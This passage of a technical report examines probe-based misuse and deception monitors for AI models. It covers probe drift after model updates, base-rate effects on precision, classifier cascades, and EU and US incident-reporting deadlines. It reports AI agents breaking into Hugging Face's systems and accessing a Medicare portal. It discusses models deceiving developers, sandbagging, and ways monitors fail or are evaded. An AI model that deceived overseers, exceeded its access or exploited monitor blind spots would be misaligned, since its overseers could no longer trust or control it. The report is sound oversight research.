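In the recommended version, u and v are each the hidden states of several layers joined into one long vector. With 300 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe learns from these lists. The list has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can be used even on another whose hidden states have a different size.

Anchored probes were tested on model updates by training probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest and then fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.012 for anchored probes. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored probes.

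It is unclear why this works. Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' hidden states from the old model in this test, so the update could not have preserved the angles between anchors and new prompts by moving both together. Recomputing the anchors' states in the new model did not reliably help. Anchored probes on a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model in most of the fine-tuning tests, losing up to 0.130. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers. The ordinary probes in this comparison each read one layer, so the figures do not separate the effect of anchoring from that of combining layers.

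Probes lose more performance when they are moved to an entirely different model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a safety classifier would call a model's answer unsafe. On one dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained on the same model and 0.864 for probes from another model. On a second dataset, the means were 0.875 and 0.836. Losses were larger at a low FPR. In a related test, where a model answered a question about the safety of its own text, moving the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and the TPR at a 10% FPR from 82% to 61%. None of these experiments measures the FPR at a frozen threshold, so an operator who adopts anchored probes would still have to check the FPR after each update.

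Ordinary probes can also keep working on a new model if it was derived from the old one. Shire and Kim describe a study by Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models Despite Rotation*, which applied probes from four base models to their instruct and distilled successors. (A distilled model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model.) Tsatsos judged the probes reusable based on their AUROC. On the distilled models, though, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful when used at their default threshold. That threshold was not set for any particular FPR, so the result shows that false alarms can increase but not how far a calibrated threshold would drift. The angle between the two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked, as did the plain angle for probes trained on different kinds of deception.

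Developers of conventional security software face a similar problem when they retrain a detector, because the new detector's scores are on a different scale. *Full-Range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Shire et al., 2026) addresses this by fitting a new calibration of the whole benign FPR curve at each release, which in effect converts a raw score into the FPR that a threshold at that score would have. A customer who wants alarms at an FPR of 1% can then keep the same setting across releases, even though the raw threshold changes. The same conversion would work for a probe when its monitored model changes, and would let customers choose different FPRs. Each new version of the model would need a fresh set of benign scores, large enough to estimate the lowest FPR that any customer chooses.

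## Rare events and the share of alarms that are true

An operator can restore a detector's false positive rate (FPR) after every update and still have almost all of its alarms be false. On a public service, benign conversations may outnumber target cases by 100,000 to 1, so even a small FPR produces far more false alarms than there are target cases.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

The formula for precision introduced earlier is an instance of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given a target case into the probability of a target case given an alarm. With π again as the base rate, dividing true alarms by false ones gives a more convenient form:

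true alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) · TPR/FPR.

The detector determines only how much an alarm multiplies the odds of a target case, which is its true positive rate (TPR) divided by its false positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds by 80. If the odds were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, they are still only about 1 to 1,250 after it.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a target case. A detector with a TPR of 80% catches 80 of the 100 target cases and misses 20. The number of false alarms depends on the FPR:

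| FPR | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80 | about 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

The table overstates precision at strict thresholds because it holds the TPR at 80%. For the two normal distributions used earlier, tightening the threshold to cut the FPR from 1% to 0.01% also lowers the TPR from 75% to 24%, and precision at the stricter threshold is about 2%. Raising the TPR improves precision only slightly. At an FPR of 1%, a detector that caught all 100 target cases would have a precision of 0.1% instead of 0.08%.

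*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem for programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 1 in 50,000. With a perfect TPR, precision is 66% at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and about 2% at an FPR of 1 in 1,000. He concluded that the FPR, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful such a system is. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario.

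Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that operators lose faith in a system when half of its alarms are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve as much analysis as true positives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal.

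Waiting for several alarms before reviewing a user can help if misuse is repeated, but it gives no protection against someone who needs only one answer. Suppose a reviewer looks at a user only after three alarms in ten conversations. With an FPR of 1% and independent alarms, about 1 in 9,000 benign users would reach three, while a user whose ten conversations were all target cases would almost certainly do so. But false alarms tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe that checked an AI agent's tool calls raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent and occurred at the intended 5% rate. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day would reach three alarms much sooner than if alarms were independent.

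Nearly all conversations without an alarm are benign, but this is weak evidence that the detector works, because nearly all conversations are benign anyway. In the example, the benign share is 99.9998% among conversations without an alarm and 99.999% among all conversations.

### Precision on a test set

A benchmark needs enough target cases to measure the TPR, so its base rate is usually far above that of real traffic. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected agent transcripts, including 2,828 for prompt injection, of which 1,881 are harmful. On those 2,828, a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% would have a precision of 94%. On the 10 million conversations, the same monitor would raise a million false alarms and have a precision of 0.008%. Because F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases, Pramod and colleagues instead report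 the TPR at an FPR below 10%. On a large public service, an FPR near that limit would still produce more false alarms than human reviewers could handle.

For the probe on tool calls, 24% of flagged calls were real leaks of information. That figure, too, holds only for the mix of leaking and harmless calls in the test.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating precision for a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know the true one. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, the defence must cut its wrong interventions to 0.1% of benign interactions to keep about the same precision. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of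 cases. An operator of an AI agent could similarly run a detector only before the agent sends data outside the company, provided that target cases are concentrated there.

### What the number of alarms reveals

At an FPR of 1%, the service in the example has about 100,000 alarms a day to review. If one person can review 200 a day, the service needs about 500 reviewers. Doubling the FPR to 2% adds about 100,000 alarms a day and requires another 500 reviewers, although the number of target cases hasn't changed. The increase in FPR measured after some model updates was much larger. An operator who cannot hire more reviewers has to leave alarms unread or read them late, which matters most when the law sets a deadline for reporting an incident.

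If the base rate doubles instead, the detector catches 160 target cases a day, up from 80. Total alarms rise by 0.08%, from 100,079 to 100,158. Even if false alarms are independent, their daily number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 315, and a 0.1% increase in traffic would add 100 alarms. Nobody would notice from the daily count that misuse had doubled. At an FPR of 0.01%, the same change raises the count by 7.4%, from 1,080 to 1,160. In general, doubling a small base rate raises the number of alarms by a percentage equal to the precision.

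To estimate the base rate from the alarms, an operator has to subtract the false ones. The alarm rate, which is the share of all cases that raise an alarm, is

alarm rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

and solving for π gives

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose the alarm rate is 1.1%, the TPR is 80%, and the operator takes the FPR to be 1%, as it was at calibration. The estimate is 0.1/79, or 0.13%, which is about 12,700 target cases in 10 million conversations a day. But if the FPR has drifted to 1.1%, the estimate is zero. The alarm rate is the same in both cases, so the operator can tell which estimate is right only by measuring the FPR again on labelled benign traffic.

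The operator would have to measure the FPR extremely precisely to detect a base rate of 1 in 100,000, because target cases that rare raise the alarm rate by only 0.0008 percentage points. To measure an FPR of 1% with a standard error that small, the operator would need about 160 million labelled benign conversations.

An error in the TPR matters less. If the TPR were 40% instead of 80%, the estimate would double from 0.13% to 0.26%. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the estimate becomes unstable only when the TPR is close to the FPR, which makes the denominator small. With a TPR of 3% and an FPR of 1%, an alarm rate of 1.1% would imply that 5% of all conversations are target cases.

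The formula can also give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a classifier that judges whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The classifier's FPR was 3.2%, based on three errors in 94 pairs, and the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged a share below 3.2%. An estimate of zero does not mean that there are no cases, and neither does a lack of alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked customer transactions handled by AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the paper notes that no reweighting of zero alarms can recover the true rate.

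The correction works much better where target cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) identifies police reports of road crashes that mention a pregnancy, about one report in a thousand. A correction over all reports would be meaningless at that rate, so the researchers applied it only to reports that a first filter had selected, of which 78% were true cases. A detector's operator can similarly label a random sample of alarms to estimate precision without knowing the FPR. At an FPR of 0.01%, 1,000 alarms contain about 74 target cases, enough for a useful estimate, but at 1% they contain only about one. Neither method counts the cases that the first filter or the detector missed.

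### Looking for missed cases

In the example at an FPR of 1%, the 20 missed target cases lie among 9.9 million conversations that raised no alarm, so a reviewer reading these at random would find about one in 495,000. Finding none in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the detector misses few. If reviewers read 100,000 of these conversations and find no target case, the detector could still be missing up to 300 a day at 95% confidence, which would make its TPR 21% instead of 80%.

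Operators have three main ways to learn more from less reading.

**Stratified sampling.** Reviewers can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of the unflagged conversations contain 12 of the 20 misses, and the other 9.8 million contain 8. If reviewers read 10,000 from each group, they will find about one miss in the first group, which counts as ten because they read about a tenth of that group. They will almost certainly find none in the second group, where a single miss would count as 980. Finding none there is compatible with up to 2,900 misses in that group. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) has a milder form of this problem in an audit of changes to security-detection rules, where the groups ranged from 73 to 5,861 changes. The paper therefore gives a separate interval for each group and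 only a point estimate for the total.

The weighted estimate is unbiased if every conversation has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the reviewers make no errors. Operators who skip the low-scoring group because it yields few attacks will count only the misses that scored close to the threshold, and will overestimate the detector's TPR. They are most likely to leave out unfamiliar attacks, which can score as low as ordinary conversations.

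*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. The system is more likely to select items with more views and higher risk scores, and a small added constant gives every item some chance of selection. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. The risk score affects only which items the system selects, and a language model labels whether they break the rule.

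Reading with a language model costs less but adds errors. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it labels as violations are not violations. The false share is larger for rarer events. A labeller with the same false positive rate, run over the 9.9 million unflagged conversations, would return 9,900 benign ones along with the target cases the detector missed. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labeller mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat an unexpected rise in violations as suspect until they have labelled the same items again and experts have checked the most influential ones.

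Sampling cannot find target cases in traffic that the service did not record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Any target cases in their exchanges would be missing from a sample of the classifiers' logs.

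**Planted test cases.** An operator can insert known target cases into the traffic and count how many raise an alarm. This requires few cases, since 80 alarms from 100 planted cases put the TPR between about 71% and 87% at 95% confidence. But the result applies only to cases like the planted ones, which people usually model on attacks they already know. Axelsson describes a test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not increase, which he suggests may be because the background traffic had stayed the same. Planted cases usually make the TPR look too high, unless the testers deliberately make them harder than real ones.

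Planted cases can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the operator chose how many to plant. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion-detection research, similarly states that its own sample of alerts and matched benign controls can't be used to estimate prevalence, recall (the TPR) or precision in operation.

User reports cost little to collect and can reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to test for, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and objecting to it. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and that some users do not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Misuse of a chatbot is probably even less visible, since a person who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it, and a user the model deceives may never find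 out.

An operator could still check how many confirmed reports concern conversations that the detector had flagged. If it had flagged 6 of 10, the estimated TPR would be 60%. This estimate is biased upwards if obvious harms are both easier to detect and more likely to be reported. It is biased downwards if an alarm blocks the answer, because the detector then prevents the harms it catches and only the ones it misses can be reported.

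### False alarms in a cascade

A second check can raise precision a great deal, provided that it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. In a cascade, the second stage sees only the cases that the first stage flagged, and a case raises a final alarm if both stages flag it. The combined FPR is

combined FPR = FPR of stage 1 × share of the benign cases flagged by stage 1 that stage 2 also flags.

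That share equals the second stage's ordinary FPR only if the two stages' errors are independent given a benign case. Suppose both stages have an FPR of 1%, and the second confirms 90% of the 80 target cases that reach it:

| Benign escalated cases that stage 2 also flags | Combined FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1%, as with independent errors | 0.01% | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
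| 20% | 0.2% | 72 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 1% | 72 | 100,000 | 0.07% |

The benign cases that reach the second stage are atypical. They include questions about overdoses and malware, which both classifiers may well flag by mistake. An operator therefore has to measure the second stage's FPR on benign cases that the first stage flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

It doesn't matter if the two scores are correlated over all traffic, since two good detectors both score target cases high. Agreement on the target cases helps the cascade catch more of them. If the stages missed target cases independently, TPRs of 80% and 90% would combine to 72%, whereas the cascade would keep the first stage's 80% if the second stage caught every case that the first one caught.

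### Anthropic's two studies

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades on prompts about biological weapons. The second stage was always their largest classifier, and the first was a probe, a smaller model, or a copy of the large model with only its last layer retrained. The best first stages cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of detection.

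Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to the probe and the large classifier making uncorrelated errors. With a low first threshold, the probe removes many benign prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few of the harmful ones. The test could not measure how often this would happen on a real service. Many of its benign prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so the FPRs were probably higher than on normal traffic. The red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) had also written their prompts against other classifiers. The researchers warn that if an attacker can reliably evade the weak first stage, the strong classifier will never check their prompts.

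*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes figures from real traffic for four systems. Three of them use an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the prompt.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic sent to stage 2 | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by red-teamers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | no second stage | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
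| One exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. The version with two text classifiers refused fewer queries, although the systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences mean little. The probe's security advantage is also uncertain, because a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for any of the other systems.

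Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, says that refusals fell by 87%, from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop does not come from the probe, because the researchers' own version of the older design already refused only 0.073% of queries. The summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are almost equal if nearly every refusal is a mistake, but neither document says how many refusals were correct. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly refused, and neither the precision nor the number of attacks can be calculated from it.

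At 10 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The second stage refuses about 1 in 110 of the conversations escalated to it and clears the rest. If 100 of the day's conversations were target cases and the system refused all of them, 2% of its refusals would be correct.

The combined FPR of this system can't be calculated by multiplying two separate rates. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's (both before the sigmoid), so a benign case that scores high on the probe is more likely to be flagged at the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result is evidence about which attacks the classifiers miss and doesn't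 show whether they make the same mistakes on benign questions.

### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 0.08% means about 1,250 alarms for each true one. If a person reviews each alarm for $2, finding one target case costs about $2,500. If a second classifier reviews each one for a tenth of a cent, the cost falls to about $1.25, and no user notices the false alarms. A first stage that only triggers a cheap check can therefore be useful even at very low precision. Google's cascade for cyber misuse relies on the same difference in cost.

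In such a system, it makes sense to choose the first threshold mainly for its TPR, because target cases that the first stage misses never reach the second. Suppose that raising the first stage's FPR from 1% to 5% would raise its TPR from 80% to 95%. The second stage would then receive 15 more target cases and 400,000 more benign ones a day. At a tenth of a cent each, the extra checks would cost $400 a day, or about $27 for each additional target case. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set the first threshold in their cascade of two text classifiers low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. The argument is weaker if the second check is slow, if it wrongly confirms many of the additional benign cases, or if a change in traffic sends it more cases than it can handle.

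Sometimes a false alarm leads to a worse answer instead of a refusal. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives but blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites the company's figure that safeguards of all kinds were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries refused in the earlier study, since one session can contain many queries.

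In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Target cases are presumably so rare that nearly all the eliminated switches were false alarms. For the same reason, the number of switches would be almost the same if the new classifier also missed more target cases. Anthropic says it verified separately that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gives no detection rate.

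## From an alarm to a legally required incident report

A detector can block an answer before anyone has checked whether the alarm was right. A report to a government takes longer, because someone at the company must find out what happened and decide whether the law covers it. The main laws on AI incidents allow between 24 hours and 15 days for a first report. Whether a company can meet the deadline depends largely on when that period starts.

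### Five moments

The event is what the law is concerned with, such as an injury or a model's attempt to get around its developer's controls. The alarm comes when a detector's score passes the threshold. Confirmation comes when a person has read the case and concluded that the alarm was right. Awareness comes when the company knows enough, as the law defines it, to be required to report. The last step is the report itself.

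Suppose a model misleads its developer on 1 March and a probe raises an alarm the same day. A reviewer opens and confirms the case on 9 March, and on 12 March the company's lawyers conclude that the law covers it. A 15-day deadline ends on 16 March if it runs from the alarm, on 24 March if it runs from confirmation, and on 27 March if it runs from the lawyers' conclusion. From the same starting points, a 72-hour deadline ends on 4 March, which is five days before anyone opens the case, on 12 March, or on 15 March.

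Some incidents never raise an alarm, and the company becomes aware of them through a user, a journalist or the victim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A correct alarm may not lead to a report. A misuse detector is usually meant to catch a type of request, whereas the laws mostly define incidents by the harm done. If a detector correctly flags a request for help with a weapon and the service refuses it, there may be nothing to report.

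### The two European duties

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. They must report any "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
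- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition leaves out near misses. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

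This duty probably does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so its duty should start on the same dates, though neither summary singles it out. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy, still shows the old date of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, although systems intended for public authorities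 must comply by August 2030.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a draft report template, and took comments on both until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page still lists both documents as drafts and still gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, so a provider should check for a final version before relying on either.

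Reports under Article 73 normally go to a national market surveillance authority. According to Orrick, the Omnibus will instead require providers supervised only by the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, to report to that office. These include companies whose system runs on a general-purpose model they developed themselves.

The second duty, in Article 55, matters more to the developers of large language models, and it already applies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

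Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code or by other means. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for a first report: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. For disruption and death, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

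### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

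Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights, if it results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, if it results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

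The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour does not count.

An alarm from a deception probe is therefore relevant to only part of the definition in SB 53. A model that lies to a customer about an aircraft's software has not deceived its developer, and a lie told in a test built to provoke lies falls under the exception. Sandbagging is harder to classify. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities is not designed to elicit deception, so deliberate underperformance there might count if it also showed an increased catastrophic risk, which a probe's score can't determine.

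New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the act, allows 72 hours from either a determination that an incident has occurred or the time the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Imminent risks have the same 24-hour limit as in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

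| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days | Becoming aware of the serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
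| RAISE Act | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |

None of these reporting provisions requires a white-box detector or sets an error rate for any kind of detector. Both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. The developers choose the method and decide how well it has to work.

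### Whether an unreviewed alarm starts the clock

None of the four rules mentions automated alarms, so the answer depends on how courts and regulators read words such as "aware" and "discovering".

Under the European rules, an unreviewed alarm is unlikely to require a report by itself. A serious incident requires harm, and a probe that scores a conversation cannot detect whether anyone was later hurt. An alarm is more useful as evidence of cause. If a provider learns of a death and then finds that the victim's conversation had raised an alarm, the alarm may help establish the reasonable likelihood of a causal link mentioned in Article 73.

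The California Legislature did not define "discovering". In ordinary language, a company has not discovered an incident if a program has flagged a case but nobody has read it, especially when nearly all such flags are false. But regulators would probably not always accept that argument from a company that leaves alarms unread for months.

New York's second trigger is the most likely to apply before an incident is confirmed. The law's sponsor also emphasises this trigger in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which describes a duty to report whenever developers reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Whether an alarm supports such a belief depends partly on the detector's precision. If 1 alarm in 1,250 is true, a single alarm is not a reasonable basis for believing even that a target case occurred. If 9 in 10 are true, an alarm is good evidence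 of a target case. But the probe's target might be any deceptive statement, while the legal test also involves subverted controls and catastrophic risk. Someone would normally have to read the case to learn those facts. The law's text does not specify whether a company has "learned" facts that sit unread in its logs.

A company could try to avoid the problem by reporting every alarm, since both states allow it to amend a report later. At 1,000 alarms a day, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 15,000 reports within one reporting period, and SB 53 requires it to review them all. The office would then have as much trouble finding the few real incidents as the company would.

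### Review time against the deadline

If reviewers spend 10 minutes on each of 1,000 alarms a day, the work takes 167 hours, so the company needs 21 people working eight hours every day of the week. Ten minutes may be enough to see that a nurse asked an ordinary question about overdoses, but it is probably too little to confirm that an agent deceived its developer, because the reviewer may have to reconstruct what the agent did over hundreds of steps.

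With too few reviewers, the delay grows every day. A team of ten reads 480 alarms a day, which leaves 520 unread. If the team reads alarms in the order they arrive, an alarm that arrives at the end of the third day waits more than three days, and one that arrives at the end of the second week waits more than 15 days.

A threshold that fails closed produces the same backlog much faster. In Shire and Kim's most extreme test, false alarms rose about fifteenfold when a base model became an instruct model. If an update did this to the service with 21 reviewers, they would face 15,000 alarms a day, which would take 2,500 hours to read. The backlog would reach three days' work within about five hours of the update and two weeks' work by the end of the first day. If California's 15-day deadline ran from the alarm, it would expire at about the time a reviewer reached a true alarm raised that evening.

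If the law counts the deadline from discovery, the company may still meet it, but the government learns of the incident two weeks later than it would have with a working threshold. The California Legislature said it required reports in order to provide prompt information about ongoing and emerging risks, and a long queue defeats that purpose even if the company reports on time.

Reviewers can reduce the delay by reading the highest-scoring cases first. This works well if the update has mostly preserved the order of the scores. The company can also use stored benign prompts to reset the threshold, then set aside the alarms that fall below it. It should keep a record of those alarms, since it is choosing not to read cases that its own detector flagged.

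### A quiet record

When a threshold fails open, the detector raises too few alarms, so no backlog builds up to reveal the problem. In the only such failure that Shire and Kim found, the false positive rate (FPR) fell to 6% of its old value and the true positive rate (TPR) fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. In a service with 100,000 conversations a day, 20 of them target cases, the same drop in TPR would reduce the number of target cases caught each day from about 15 to about 7.

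| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 60 |
| Target cases caught | 15 | 7 |
| Target cases missed | 5 | 13 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 11% |
| Review time | 169 hours | 11 hours |

The company can observe four of these figures: false alarms, cases caught, precision and review time. Three look like improvements, and the fall in cases caught looks like a fall in misuse. Only the number of missed cases shows the failure, and the company cannot learn that number from its alarms.

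The reporting laws don't correct for missed incidents. If the deadline starts at discovery, a provider with a poor detector can miss incidents and still have a perfect record of timely reports. A regulator who sees few reports from a provider therefore can't conclude that few incidents occurred.

### Discovery long after the event

OpenAI's experience in Australia shows how long the early stages can take. In June 2026, one of the company's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and gave notice on 10 September. Discovery therefore took 32 to 91 days, and notice took another 10 to 40. The case illustrates only these delays and is not evidence about any probe.

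The American and European rules may not cover such a case, but their deadlines are useful for comparison. Under a 15-day deadline from discovery, the notice would have been on time only if OpenAI discovered the access on 26 August or later. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have passed by 3 September. Neither deadline would have shortened the first interval, but a better detector might have.

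In another case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. As Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI disclosed five days later that agents built on two of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities. For that test, researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. A detector switched off for a test raises no alarms and leaves no record, even if the test affects outside systems.

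The legal position of such tests is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, but it does not exempt real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes a contained test and attacks real systems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

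TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to two gaps in the reporting rules. First, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model. Second, no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways that nobody intended but without concrete consequences. Nobody had shown measurable harm in the wiki case, and although OpenAI filed a report, it is unclear under which obligation. The second gap matters for white-box detectors because they can flag an intention or a hidden goal before it has caused harm, and in Europe such an early alarm is the kind least likely to require a report.

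### Recalibrating on a schedule and after changes

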